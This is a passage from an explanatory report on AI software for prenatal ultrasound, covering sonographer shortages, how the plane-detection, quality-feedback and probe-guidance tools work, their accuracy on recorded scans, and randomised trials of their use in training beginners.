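Access to ultrasound also varies within countries, which national averages don't show. *Health professionals' experiences and views on obstetric ultrasound in Rwanda* surveyed staff at 108 facilities in 2016 and 2017, who reported that ultrasound was commonly available in hospitals but rarely in health centres. Rural access can be limited in rich countries too. In *Antenatal ultrasound needs-analysis survey of Australian rural/remote healthcare clinicians*, 39% of respondents said their clinic did not use antenatal ultrasound, and a third had no machine.

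### Shifting scans to midwives and nurses

Task-shifting means that staff with shorter training take on work that specialists usually do. In antenatal care, midwives or nurses do the basic scan and refer women with suspected problems to a specialist. Noguchi and colleagues describe this tiered approach as common. Most of the Rwandan staff, whatever their profession, thought maternity care would improve if midwives learned basic scanning.

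Midwives in several African countries have successfully learned to perform ultrasound scans, according to *AI-enabled obstetric point-of-care ultrasound as an emerging technology* (Della Ripa, Santos and Walker, 2025). They could, for example, accurately identify twins and babies that were not lying head down. However, scanning added to their workload, and services stopped when trained midwives moved to other jobs.

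Noguchi and colleagues allow 15 to 45 minutes per scan, so a clinic with 1,000 pregnancies a year would need an extra 250 to 750 hours a year to provide one scan for each. By Chudleigh's estimate of a British sonographer's working year, that is 15% to 45% of a full-time post. If the clinic hires nobody, midwives must take those hours from other care.

A large trial tested this policy in Pakistan, Kenya, Zambia, Guatemala and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Health workers at primary clinics learned to scan women twice during pregnancy and refer those with complications. WHO reports that the programme had no demonstrable effect on maternal deaths, stillbirths, newborn deaths or low birth weight. (WHO left the trial out of its main analysis because the second scan came after 32 weeks.)

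One possible reason is that finding a problem helps only if someone can treat it. In *Challenges of Implementing Antenatal Ultrasound Screening in a Rural Study Site*, Swanson, Lokangaka and colleagues (2017) describe a well-funded ultrasound project in the Congo that struggled with electricity, security and maintenance. They advise future projects to make sure first that women can reach and afford a referral hospital. AI that made scanning easier would not solve those problems.

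### Two different demands on AI

Because of these shortages, rich countries mainly want tools that save trained staff time, while clinics without sonographers want tools that let people with little training scan. Evidence that a tool does one doesn't show that it can do the other.

A qualified sonographer can work faster with a tool that stores images and takes measurements automatically, because they already know how to find the planes and can overrule the software when it is wrong. Day and colleagues tested such a tool with qualified sonographers. A midwife who can't find the planes gains nothing from faster storage and may not notice a bad measurement. Conversely, software that estimates the age of a fetus from simple sweeps of the probe could be valuable in a rural clinic without saving any time for a sonographer who must still check the heart, face and spine.

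The two uses also need different comparisons. To show that a tool saves time, researchers should compare qualified sonographers with and without it, and check that detection doesn't fall. To show that a tool lets untrained operators scan, they should compare those operators with a qualified sonographer, or with no scan where that is the real alternative. Results that would clearly improve care in a clinic with no ultrasound could mean worse care in a British hospital.

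How much staff time is saved depends on which scans become shorter. In Chudleigh's example department, cutting 10 minutes from each of the 5,700 appointments between 18 and 23 weeks would save 950 hours a year, or just over half of a full-time sonographer's hours. Cutting 10 minutes from each of the 17,950 later appointments would save about 3,000 hours, or the hours of 1.8 sonographers. If 24% of the department's posts were vacant and its nine sonographers filled the rest, it would be short of about three. A tool for growth scans could therefore ease the shortage more than one for the anomaly scan. Shorter scans would also free machines, but only if the hospital booked shorter appointments.

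### Remedies other than AI

Training more sonographers is the most obvious alternative, but supervisors are scarce too. In the 2019 British census, 64 organisations had 99 trainees due to qualify within a year, while 68 organisations had about 123 unfilled posts. One manager of a small department wanted to train more people but could take only one student at a time. In Australia, some employers receive more than 100 applications for a training post, so a lack of interest isn't the problem. American enrolment is flat, at 5,511 students in 2024 and 5,501 in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *ASRT*.

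Keeping existing staff would help sooner. In Australia, 38% of sonographers expect to retire within ten years, though only 18% will reach retirement age in that time. British managers complain of low pay and limited career progression. Some vacancies are deliberate because most NHS trusts have frozen recruitment to save money, according to *Ultrasound Professionals Launch Manifesto to Reduce Patient Waiting Times* (2026), a joint statement by the British Medical Ultrasound Society and four other organisations. The five organisations want the government to ban freezes at trusts that miss their diagnostic targets, protect time for training and regulate sonographers by law.

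Simulators let trainees practise without a patient, which could reduce the load on supervisors, but Noguchi and colleagues describe their use in poorer settings as still under investigation. A specialist reviewing images remotely can correct recognition errors but can't recover a plane that nobody obtained. Kumari and Meena (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* that remote review also needs a reliable internet connection, which many clinics lack.

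AI could delay these remedies. Training sonographers is slow and expensive, so a health service that expects software to close the gap may put off paying for more training places. If the software then saves less time than expected, the service will be short of both sonographers and the experienced staff who could train new ones. But Health New Zealand, which runs the country's public hospitals, plans to use AI and remote reporting alongside 100 new training places shared among sonography and other professions. It also wants private clinics to train more people.

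AI might make training easier if hospitals used the time it saved for teaching. The 950 hours in the example above would let six sonographers each teach for half a day a week. However, a hospital with a long waiting list may prefer to book more scans.

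## How the tools work and how they perform on recorded scans

AI software for prenatal ultrasound offers three main kinds of help during a scan. Plane detection identifies which standard plane, if any, is on the screen. Quality feedback indicates whether the plane is good enough and which structures are missing. Probe guidance gives the operator directions for moving the probe to reach a plane. Developers usually test all three on recorded scans first, because a mistake on a recording can't harm anyone.

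### Labelling every frame

Early programs looked for features that engineers had specified by hand. *Artificial intelligence in assisted localization of fetal ultrasound standard planes* describes a 2013 program for the abdominal plane that checked whether the stomach, umbilical vein and spine lay in the expected positions relative to one another. In a test on 100 videos, it found the plane correctly in 81% of cases, compared with 31% for a standard method of the time.

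SonoNet, which Baumgartner and colleagues published in 2016, uses a neural network instead. The network learns from labelled examples which patterns of pixels go with each plane, so nobody has to describe to it what a stomach looks like. The examples were 27,731 images of 13 planes, which 45 expert sonographers had saved and labelled during 2,694 routine scans. The researchers added a "background" class, made up mostly of random frames captured while the probe was moving. They also erased the captions that sonographers had typed on the images, so that the network would have to learn the anatomy.

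SonoNet processes each frame of the video as follows:

1. It crops the frame to the ultrasound picture and shrinks it to 224 by 288 pixels.
2. Layers of filters pick out edges and textures and combine them into larger shapes. For each of the 14 classes (13 planes and background), the last layer produces a coarse map of how strongly each part of the picture resembles that class.
3. Averaging each map gives one score per class, *a*.
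4. A formula turns the 14 scores into confidences that add up to 1. The confidence for class *k* is e^(a_k) ÷ (e^(a_1) + … + e^(a_14)).
5. The class with the highest confidence becomes the frame's label.

If the four-chamber view scores 5, background scores 3 and the other twelve classes score 0, the confidence is 82% for the four-chamber view and 11% for background. These figures only compare the 14 classes with one another. SonoNet assigns every picture to one of these classes, even if the picture is unlike anything in its training data. High confidence also doesn't mean that the plane is good enough to measure.

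The software records its confidence for each plane throughout the scan and saves the frame where it was highest. The sonographer doesn't have to freeze the screen, and the SonoNet group argues in *Artificial intelligence, fetal echocardiography, and congenital heart disease* that this makes it possible to concentrate on looking for abnormalities. The tool in the trial by Day and colleagues also labels every frame as one of 13 planes or background, according to *Video Clip Extraction From Fetal Ultrasound Scans Using Artificial Intelligence*.

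The table gives some of SonoNet's results. Recall is the share of frames showing a plane that the software labels correctly. Precision is the share of frames with a given label that really show that plane. For the last column, the software picked one frame per plane from each of 110 complete scans, and two clinicians checked its choices.

| Plane | Precision | Recall | Correct frame picked from whole scan |
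|---|---|---|---|
| Head (transventricular) | 86% | 98% | 100% |
| Abdomen | 93% | 90% | 89% |
| Femur | 87% | 93% | 97% |
| Kidneys | 77% | 77% | 78% |
| Four-chamber view | 81% | 73% | 95% |
| Left ventricular outflow tract | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Right ventricular outflow tract | 60% | 58% | 73% |
| Three-vessel view | 68% | 59% | 82% |
| Average of all 13 planes | 77% | 84% | 90% |

SonoNet did worst on the heart views, where it picked the correct frame 82% of the time, compared with 96% for the other planes. It often confused the right outflow view with the three-vessel view, which differs only slightly in probe angle. The Dutch sonographers who missed heart defects were also weakest on the outflow views, so the software is least reliable on some of the planes where people most need help.

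SonoNet's true precision is probably higher than the table shows. Baumgartner and colleagues found that many of the frames counted as false labels did show the plane, and that the error was in the reference data. But they took background frames only from moments when the probe was moving, which makes the test easier because it includes few frames in which someone holds the probe still over a plane that is almost right. Beginners may produce many such frames.

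### How many false labels a scan produces

SonoNet labelled 99% of background frames correctly. A 20-minute scan at 30 frames a second has 36,000 frames, so a 1% error rate could produce up to 360 wrong labels.

Much more than 1% of the plane labels are wrong, because standard planes are rare. Baumgartner and colleagues' test had about 24 background frames for every frame showing a standard plane, which they considered realistic. At that ratio, the 36,000 frames would include 1,440 that show a standard plane and 34,560 that don't. Software with a recall of 84% would label 1,210 of the standard frames correctly, and a 1% error rate on the background would add 346 false labels. About 22% of the frames labelled as a standard plane would be background.

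Saving only the best frame for each plane cuts these 1,556 labelled frames to 13 pictures. A false label then does harm only if its frame scores higher than every true frame of the same plane. This works well if the operator obtained the plane. But if a beginner never obtains the left outflow view, the software has no true frame and saves the highest-scoring false one. If the 346 false labels were spread evenly over the 13 planes, it would have about 27 to choose from. The scan then looks complete when it isn't, which is a masked error. A minimum confidence score would block some of these false pictures but also reject some true ones.

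The software can also wait until several frames in a row have the same label. This removes fewer errors than it would if errors were independent, because neighbouring frames look almost identical and an error in one is likely to recur in the next. With independent errors, two in a row would happen about 36,000 × 0.01² = 3.6 times per scan, and three in a row about 0.04 times. But if the 360 errors came in 24 half-second runs of 15 frames, waiting for three matching frames would remove none of the runs. Waiting for a full second would remove them all, along with any true plane that the operator held for less than a second. Neither rule helps if a beginner holds the probe still over the wrong plane.

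Combining neighbouring frames can make detection more stable. In a blind sweep, the operator moves the probe in a fixed pattern without reading the screen. The abdominal plane comes into view gradually, so it is hard to tell from single frames where it begins. In *Structure-Augmented Standard Plane Detection with Temporal Aggregation in Blind-Sweep Fetal Ultrasound*, Niu, Zhao and Men (2026) combined neighbouring frames using a sliding window and added software that highlights the abdomen. Together, these made detection more accurate and more stable.

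Another option is to measure many frames and combine the results. *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics*, a 2026 review, describes a system by Venturini and colleagues that does this over the whole examination. They trained it on 48 million video frames, and its measurements matched those of expert sonographers. Averaging reduces random error: if 25 independent readings each vary by 5 mm, their average varies by 1 mm. Averaging can't remove an error that all the readings share, such as the error from taking every slice too high.

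### Grading a plane and naming what is missing

A correctly labeled frame can still be a poor view of the plane, so quality feedback checks which structures the image contains. The prenatal-screening artificial intelligence system (PSAIS), whose results were published in 2023, first finds the body region, then looks for the structures the plane should show and names any that are missing. For example, if such software finds the head and thalami but no cavum septi pellucidi, the operator knows which landmark to look for, but not which way to move the probe.

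PSAIS uses YOLOv3, a fast network that draws boxes around objects in a picture. The developers trained it on 134,696 images from fetuses of 18 to 32 weeks and tested it on 12,697 images from 836 scan videos recorded at four hospitals. Experts checked the results blind. The test covered 19 standard views and measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the software gives a random image of a given view a higher score than a random image of something else. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

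| Test | AUC, each view counted equally | AUC, all images pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | 0.943 (0.815 to 1.000) | 0.974 (0.970 to 0.979) |
| External | 0.958 (0.864 to 1.000) | 0.973 (0.965 to 0.981) |

The wide intervals in the middle column suggest that PSAIS handled some views much better than others. On images that were close to a standard view but not good enough, it labelled the key structures accurately and indicated the missing ones in 90.9% of cases. Beginners are likely to produce many such images. The sample contained roughly equal numbers of standard, near-standard and background images. Most of a real scan is background, so false labels would be more of a problem in practice. A randomised trial has since tested PSAIS for training beginners.

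The feedback could mislead a beginner when a structure is missing because of a defect. If a fetus has no cavum septi pellucidi, software of this kind could give the same message as it would for a badly placed probe.

Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, built a model that explains its grades. It outlines the landmarks and assesses features that clinicians use, such as whether a landmark is present, then bases its grade on these. They developed it with 9,352 images and tested it on 100 videos. It classified 96.3% correctly and graded the quality of planes about as well as clinicians did.

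The explanations were less reliable than the classifications. Expert clinicians agreed with the model's outlines in 83.3% of cases and with its explanations in 74.2%. A panel of clinicians found the outlines useful in 72.4% of cases and the explanations useful in 75.0%. These figures matter more than the 96.3% for classification to a trainee trying to improve a picture, because the trainee acts on the explanation.

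Bashir and colleagues also found that they could use the model's scores to distinguish clinicians with different levels of experience, so software like this might help to measure trainees' learning curves.

Quality scores can also improve the automatic saving of frames. SonoNet keeps the frame with the most certain label, which may not be the clearest image. The software in *AI supported fetal echocardiography with quality assessment* scores each heart image for visible anatomy and clarity, and keeps the frame with the highest score.

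### Auditing images after the scan

The same methods can check saved images after the appointment. Dutch assessors grade only a small sample of each sonographer's scans, but software could grade all of them. In *Effectiveness and clinical impact of using deep learning for first-trimester fetal ultrasound*, Cao, Li and colleagues describe a system they developed to audit four planes from the first-trimester scan. One network finds the structures and another grades the image. The system takes 0.05 seconds per image, while experts take more than 20 seconds.

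In the internal test, the system graded the overall quality of a plane correctly 88.1% of the time. In two clinical tests, its agreement with experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged more than 0.8 for all four planes. (Kappa is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree.)

Cao and colleagues then gave radiologists feedback from the system. The share of junior radiologists' images that met the standard rose from 80.8% (462 of 572) before the feedback to 88.5% (432 of 488) afterwards. For mid-level radiologists, it rose from 86.7% to 91.8%. The juniors' rate rose by 13 to 14 percentage points on two planes but fell from 88.7% to 87.4% on a third. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, some of the improvement may have come from practice or from patients who were easier to scan. The comparison also didn't measure whether radiologists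 detected more defects.

Kumari and Meena describe a much larger audit by Zhao and colleagues in Guizhou, a province in south-west China. It covered 34 hospitals over 36 months and included 551,144 images from 61,959 examinations. The share of first-trimester scans that fully met the standard rose from 39.5% to 82.1%, and other kinds of scan improved too. Zhao and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown a direct link between these better images and better outcomes for babies. If the same software was used to measure the improvement, part of the rise could also come from staff learning which images it scores highly.

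### Telling the operator how to move the probe

*Automatic Probe Movement Guidance for Freehand Obstetric Ultrasound* (Droste, Drukker and colleagues, 2020) presented US-GuideNet, the first system to suggest probe movements for ordinary prenatal scans. The researchers attached a small motion sensor to the probe of a standard machine. At each moment, the network takes in the current image, the probe's latest rotation and a running summary of what came before, and suggests a rotation.

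The researchers tried two kinds of suggestion. Goal prediction estimates the rotation that would take the probe straight to the standard plane. Action prediction estimates the next small rotation that an expert would make. If the head plane is 30 degrees away but an expert would first turn the other way to find the spine, goal prediction should suggest the 30-degree turn, and action prediction should suggest the start of the turn toward the spine. The direct turn is better if the software can locate the plane. If the video so far has shown only a shoulder, the software may not have enough information to do that, but it may still be able to predict what an expert would do next.

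The network learned by imitating experts. The data came from 464 scans in which 17 accredited sonographers found a plane 5,079 times. Droste and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the scans and tested it on the rest, using the head, abdominal and femur planes. They counted a suggestion as correct if following it would have reduced the angle to the target.

| Suggestion | Target | Correct when close | Correct when far away |
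|---|---|---|---|
| Goal prediction | The standard plane | 42.2% (within 6 degrees) | 88.8% (over 30 degrees) |
| Action prediction | The expert's next position | 38.0% (within 1.5 degrees) | 90.9% (over 3 degrees) |

The paper's abstract reports accuracies of 88.8% and 90.9%, but these apply only to the larger angles. The scoring is also lenient. A suggestion counts as correct if it brings the probe any closer to the target, even from 40 degrees away to 39, so a tiny turn in a random direction would be correct about half the time. Near the target, accuracy can fall below half because a larger turn can overshoot. Within 6 degrees of the target, goal prediction was no better than continuing to turn the probe in the same direction.

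An angle error of 6 degrees makes the head circumference measurement only about 0.3 mm too short in the egg-shaped model skull. Sliding the probe to the right level matters much more, since a slice at the perfect angle but 10 mm too high would make the fetus appear about ten days too young. US-GuideNet can't help with this because its sensor doesn't measure position accurately. Goal prediction at large angles was less accurate for the femur (81.0%) than for the abdomen (92.1%). Droste and colleagues suggest that this is because the fetus moves its legs.

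Later researchers tried to work out the probe's position from the picture, without a sensor. In *Ultrasound plane pose regression*, Di Vece, Le Lous and colleagues (2023) used three-dimensional scans of six normal fetal brains. They aligned the scans so that each structure had the same coordinates in every brain, then digitally cut each scan into 22,029 slices. Because they knew where every slice came from, they could train a network to estimate its position and angle from the picture. The median errors were 2.97 mm in position and 6.63 degrees in angle, but six normal brains cover little of the variation between fetuses.

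The group's newer work, revised in 2026, turns this estimate into a signal that shows the operator whether the slice is getting closer to the head plane, but not which way to move. On slices from the six brains, the version built for real videos had median errors of 2.7 mm and 8.2 degrees, but the worst errors were 44 mm and 177 degrees.

Di Vece and colleagues then applied the system to recordings of 17 routine scans. They ranked the moments in each recording by estimated distance from the head plane, from 0 for the closest to 100 for the furthest. The moments at which operators froze the picture had an average rank of 45.6, barely better than picking at random. The best moment within a second either side of each freeze averaged 34.5, which the researchers take as a sign that operators freeze near the closest point. However, some improvement was guaranteed because the window included the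 frozen moment itself.

The estimated distance didn't predict how an obstetrician rated the frozen pictures either (correlation −0.29, P = 0.26). This is weak evidence against the system, because there were only 17 pictures and most had high ratings. A picture taken in the right place can still be blurred, shadowed or poorly magnified, so position guidance would also need feedback on picture quality. Pose-GuideNet, another system without a sensor, does suggest a direction by matching the picture to a three-dimensional atlas of the fetal brain. Di Vece and colleagues note that researchers have tested methods like this mainly on carefully selected data.

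Researchers have gone further with the adult heart. *EchoWorld* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used scans that sonographers made with a probe on a robotic arm, which recorded the probe's position as well as its angle. The data contained more than a million images from over 200 scans. The network first learned to fill in hidden parts of an image and to predict how the image would change if the probe moved. It then learned which movements lead to each of ten standard planes, and made smaller errors than earlier methods.

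*Ultrasound Operator Guidance Using World Modeling and Retrieval Based Action Planning* (October 2026) proposes planning several movements ahead, because one image may not show where the probe is. A cross-section of a blood vessel or a fetal limb, for example, looks much the same all the way along, so the most useful next move may be one that gives more information about the probe's position. But unlike an adult's heart, which stays in one place in the chest, a fetus may roll over before the operator has carried out the plan.

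### Unfamiliar machines and patients

A network learns from the images in its training data, so it can be less accurate on images that look different, even when they show the same anatomy. Ultrasound machines differ in contrast, sharpness and screen layout, and images also vary with the mother's build and the age of the fetus. Di Vece and colleagues expect their system to become unreliable in the third trimester, when the skull has hardened and hides more of the brain.

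SonoNet was trained on data from eight machines of a single model, the GE Voluson E8. Di Vece and colleagues tested it on 17 scans from the same model of machine, but its accuracy still fell when operators zoomed in or repositioned the probe. SonoNet needs the ultrasound picture to be centred and about the same size throughout, so the researchers had to write extra software to follow the picture around the screen and crop it.

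The heart software that scores image quality was not trained on colour Doppler, an overlay that shows blood flow. When its developers compared its choices with the clinicians' saved images, they therefore had to leave out several views that a clinician had saved only with colour Doppler.

The tools may work less well with cheaper machines. Kumari and Meena describe work by Boumeridja and colleagues on images from five developing countries, where low-cost probes often produce less detailed pictures. Automatic plane recognition was more accurate when other software sharpened the images first. A network that works well on a hospital's best machine may therefore need adapting before a rural clinic can rely on it.

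PSAIS did about as well in its external test as in its internal one. Morisset, Amabile and colleagues presented a larger test in February 2026, in *Performance of AI for Automatic Detection and Localization of Fetal Ultrasound Views and Structures*. Four of the five authors work for Sonio, a French company that makes ultrasound software. They collected 34,001 images from 69 centres in the United States, Europe and Africa, and 18 expert sonographers labelled them. The software had a sensitivity of 89.6% for 20 first-trimester planes and 90.6% for 41 planes from later in pregnancy.

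The researchers also compared results by machine manufacturer, region, the mother's age, body mass index (BMI) and ethnicity, and the age of the fetus. In their abstract, they describe performance as robust in every group but give no figures. The overall average could be high even if the software performed poorly in one group. For example, if 5% of the later images came from one manufacturer and the software recognised only 70% of the planes in them, it could still reach 90.6% overall by recognising 91.7% of the rest.

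Even good figures for each group would apply only to the images that sonographers saved. At the same conference, Stokes, Kostamo and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Maternal Obesity on Ultrasound Clearance Rates of Fetal Cardiac and Spine Anatomy*, reported how often sonographers obtained the required views in women with a BMI above 30. Among those with a BMI of 50 or more, sonographers obtained all the views at the first scan in only 28% of cases, rising to 76% after repeat scans. Saved images don't include the views that nobody obtained, so testing software on them can't show whether it would have helped sonographers find those views.

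### Abnormal fetuses and skilled operators

Most recordings come from routine scans, which rarely show a defect. Baumgartner and colleagues didn't exclude abnormal fetuses, but at the usual rate of congenital heart disease, their 110 complete scans probably included one case at most. The results therefore provide almost no evidence of how SonoNet labels an abnormal heart. It might label a badly distorted four-chamber view as background, in which case the user could at least see that the plane was missing. It might also label the image as a four-chamber view with high confidence, which could lead to a masked error.

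Some researchers deliberately exclude abnormal fetuses. *Artificial intelligence assistance for fetal development* reports a test of automatic measurement in Shenzhen, for which two radiologists with more than ten years' experience scanned 700 women with healthy single pregnancies. Two other experts then graded the images, and the researchers kept only those that both experts considered standard planes, which left 642 cases. The study therefore shows how well the software measures fetuses only when the fetus is normal and the plane is good.

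Other studies have included abnormal fetuses, but their images usually came from very skilled people. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) used scans by more than 100 radiologists with 8 to 30 years' experience, working on high-end machines from three manufacturers. Three even more experienced radiologists checked that each case included adequate views. In *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations*, doctors read stored images and videos of fetal brains with and without help from AI. Studies like these test whether software can reduce recognition errors once someone has obtained a good view, but they don't test whether a beginner could obtain that view.

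The recordings from the trial by Day and colleagues are more useful here because a third of the fetuses had heart defects and the tool had to find the planes in ordinary scanning video. But the sonographers were qualified, and a beginner's video would probably contain more frames that nearly show the right plane and fewer good ones for the software to choose from.

US-GuideNet has a similar problem because its training clips covered at most the last ten seconds before an expert reached a plane, when the probe was usually in the right area. Someone who has never scanned before may have the probe at the wrong end of the fetus, and the clips contain few examples of what to do next from there.

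Recorded scans also can't show what would have happened if the sonographer had followed the software's advice. If the software suggests tilting left but the sonographer tilted right, the next frame shows only the result of tilting right. A live operator may turn the probe too far or misunderstand the instruction, and either mistake can produce a view that the training data doesn't cover. With plane detection, a beginner might stop searching as soon as a label appears, even if a better plane is a few degrees away.

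## Randomised trials with trainees

Only live scanning can show how people respond to a tool's advice. A randomised trial assigns the tool at random, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. This avoids a weakness of before-and-after studies such as the image audit by Cao and colleagues, where practice may explain some of the improvement.

### Eighty practice scans, with and without AI

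Lei and colleagues (2024) ran the main trial with beginners, published in *Ultrasound in Obstetrics & Gynecology*. They recruited 32 residents (doctors training in a specialty) who were new to obstetric scanning. One group practised with PSAIS, the software that recognises a plane and names any missing structures, and the other practised without it. Each resident did four cycles of 20 practice scans and took a test after each cycle. Neither group could use the software in the tests.

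Residents who had practised with PSAIS needed fewer cycles to reach a score of 80% from expert graders (P = 0.037). They also obtained better views in the third and fourth cycles, and their ratings of their own images were closer to the experts'.

If PSAIS made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4 times in 100. This is moderate evidence of a benefit, but the P value doesn't measure its size. A trainee who reaches the standard one cycle sooner does 20 fewer practice scans, which saves ten hours at half an hour per scan. Even the full course of 80 scans is short, since the Dutch sonographers in van Nisselrooij and colleagues' study of missed heart defects did about 80 anomaly scans every ten to twelve weeks.

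The trial included 2,720 scans, but its conclusions rest on 32 people. Scans by the same person tend to resemble one another, so each extra scan adds less information than a scan by someone new. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of scans by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of scans per person and ρ is the correlation between two scans by the same person. Here m is 85. If ρ were 0.1, the 2,720 scans would be worth about 289 independent ones. Most of them were also for practice. Each resident did 80 practice scans, which leaves five for testing, enough for one before the training and one after each cycle.

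One strength of the trial is that both groups practised the same amount. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality* (Lenning, Garrison and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial by Baum and colleagues in which residents learned to scan the adult heart. Those who practised with AI for two weeks did better in the final assessment, but they also made a median of 5.5 practice attempts, compared with 2 in the other group, so some of their advantage may have come from the extra practice.

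In Lei and colleagues' trial, the better views appeared only after at least 40 practice scans. A clinic that gives newcomers just a few days of practice might gain little from the software, although a trial of this size could easily have missed a small early benefit. All the residents trained at one centre, so the result also depends on how well that centre teaches without AI. They scanned selected pregnancies, and the benefit may differ for the harder scans in an ordinary clinic.

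### Learning and assisted performance

Assisted performance is how well someone scans with the tool on, while learning is the improvement that remains when it is off. A trainee who moves the probe around until a label appears may collect a full set of planes with the software but be unable to find them without it, and a test with the tool on would not reveal this. Lei and colleagues tested residents without PSAIS, so any advantage had to come from what the residents had learned.

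*Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* measured both with the same software, which looks for cleft lip and palate in stored ultrasound pictures. To measure assisted performance, the researchers had three junior radiologists read the pictures alone and then, after a break, with the software's help. The sensitivity of their majority verdict rose from 89.9% to 96.1%.

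A separate pilot measured learning among 12 trainees and 12 junior radiologists. Everyone attended a lecture, then completed four rounds of training and testing. In each round, they studied 20 cases along with the correct diagnoses. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw the software's analysis, which included boxes around the important structures and a suggested diagnosis. Everyone then took an exam without the software, with 200 cases that stayed the same in every round and 100 new ones.

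| Experience group | Training | Sensitivity on repeated cases, across the four exams | Average accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate group | With AI | 68 to 72% | 90.9% |
| Less accurate group | Without AI | 55 to 63% | 89.5% |
| More accurate group | With AI | 86 to 90% | 97.1% |
| More accurate group | Without AI | 77 to 83% | 95.8% |

(The paper's results section treats the more accurate group as the junior radiologists, but its methods section labels them as the trainees.)

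The new cases are the better test of learning because participants could not remember them from an earlier exam. AI training added only 1.3 or 1.4 percentage points on these cases, or about one more correct diagnosis per hundred. The difference was statistically significant only in the more accurate group. The gap in sensitivity on the repeated cases was larger, but each figure comes from six people, so differences in ability before the training could explain part of it. The pilot also tested only recognition, since participants did not have to obtain the images themselves.

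*Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations* reports a larger trial of assisted performance, in which 36 doctors with different levels of expertise read 709 images and videos of fetal brains. Their average accuracy was 73% unaided, 80% when they used the software from the start and 82% when they made their own judgement before consulting it. The median time per item was 6 seconds unaided, 7 seconds with the software from the start and 11 seconds when they judged first. These results show that the software helped while the doctors were using it, but not whether they would read better without it afterwards.

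A trial in another field found a clearer effect on learning. In *Effect of an AI-Assisted Positron Emission Tomography/Computed Tomography Analysis Platform* (Zhang, 2026), 68 medical imaging students learned, with or without AI, to read PET/CT scans, which combine an X-ray picture of the body with a map of where a radioactive tracer collects. Both groups had the same teachers, cases and hours of training, and took the final test without AI. The median score was 21.0 out of 30 for students trained with AI and 16.5 for the others.

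The AI-trained students were better at locating lesions, measuring their tracer uptake and writing a diagnosis. The difference in the number of lesions found was borderline but not significant (P = 0.05). Because the students worked from finished images, the trial doesn't show whether AI teaches people to handle a probe.

Trainees' performance with the software matters more if they will work in a hospital that has it on every machine, whereas what they have learned to do without it matters more for midwives being trained for clinics that lack it. Even in a hospital that always has the software, staff need to have learned enough to notice when it is wrong. Using it may also cause qualified staff to lose skills they already have.

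### Why self-rating matters

A repeat scan or a second opinion can correct an acquisition error only if the sonographer notices that the picture is inadequate. Suppose 30 of every 100 pictures that a trainee takes are inadequate. A trainee who notices half of them accepts 15 bad pictures, while one who is no better at obtaining the planes but notices 80% accepts 6. The closer agreement between residents and experts in Lei and colleagues' trial could therefore matter as much as the better views.

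However, trainees can agree more closely with experts without judging pictures any better. A trainee who calls every picture adequate will agree with the experts 70% of the time if 70% of the pictures are adequate, and 90% of the time if 90% are. By the third cycle, the residents trained with PSAIS were obtaining better views, which may explain some of the closer agreement. The share of inadequate pictures that trainees identified as inadequate would measure their judgement more directly.

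AI-assisted training may also raise confidence more than skill. In *Learning curve analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied anaesthesia residents learning to numb the sciatic nerve behind the knee. Those who trained with AI were more confident, but the two groups' success rates did not differ significantly. The study was a small pilot, so it may have missed a real difference. If trainees in prenatal scanning also gained more confidence than skill, they would be more likely to accept a bad scan plane.

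### Simple labels, explanations or a poster

PSAIS names the missing structures, but simpler software could just report whether the plane is good enough. A Danish trial called SCAN-AId was designed to compare these two kinds of feedback. *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (Wong, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) describes a small pilot of the same comparison at Rigshospitalet, a Copenhagen hospital. Six medical students scanned two volunteers in the third trimester, looking for the head, abdominal and femur planes.

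Two students saw which landmarks were present or missing. Two others saw only whether the software classed the image as a standard plane, close to one or unknown, and the last two had no help. The feedback appeared on a tablet beside the machine. The software took more than a second to process each frame, and all four students who used it wanted it to run faster.

These four students moved the probe blindly until the software signalled that they had reached a plane. They also had difficulty identifying which plane they were looking at. Three of them wanted to know which way to move the probe, especially when looking for the femur. Of the two students who were shown which landmarks were visible, one found this helpful and the other was neutral. Six students are too few to compare the kinds of feedback, but the four students' blind searching shows how someone could obtain a plane without learning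 the anatomy, and so be unable to spot a false label.

Two experienced users behaved differently. An obstetrician saved several pictures during the scan and used the software afterwards to choose the best ones. A sonographer relied mostly on their own judgement but thought the tool could help beginners.

SCAN-AId planned to recruit 75 medical students with no training in fetal or abdominal ultrasound. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Support in Novice's Decision-making for Ultrasound Fetal Weight Estimation (scan-AId)* describes three groups:

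- The first group gets a simple label: "standard plane", "non standard plane" or "off plane".
- The second group gets an explanation, with the anatomical structures outlined and described.
- The control group has a poster of the standard planes.

One student from each group scans the same woman and estimates the weight of her fetus. The position of the fetus and the mother's build should therefore affect all three groups similarly. With 75 students, this design needs 25 women. The researchers also planned to assess image quality, the mental effort of using the software and how usable the students found it.

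Comparing the software with a poster makes the trial more informative, because the software is only worth paying for if it works better than a poster. If the simple labels work as well as the explanations, developers could leave out the explanations, which clinicians in Bashir and colleagues' study often disagreed with. But the students use the software during the assessed scans, so the trial measures how well they scan with help, not how much they learn.

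The students are judged against an expert's estimate of fetal weight from the previous five days, which could itself be wrong by 10% or more. The trial excludes women with a body mass index of 30 or above, diabetes or too little amniotic fluid, and fetuses with anomalies. Many of the excluded scans would be difficult, and diabetes can make a fetus unusually large, so the trial leaves out some of the pregnancies in which an accurate weight matters most.

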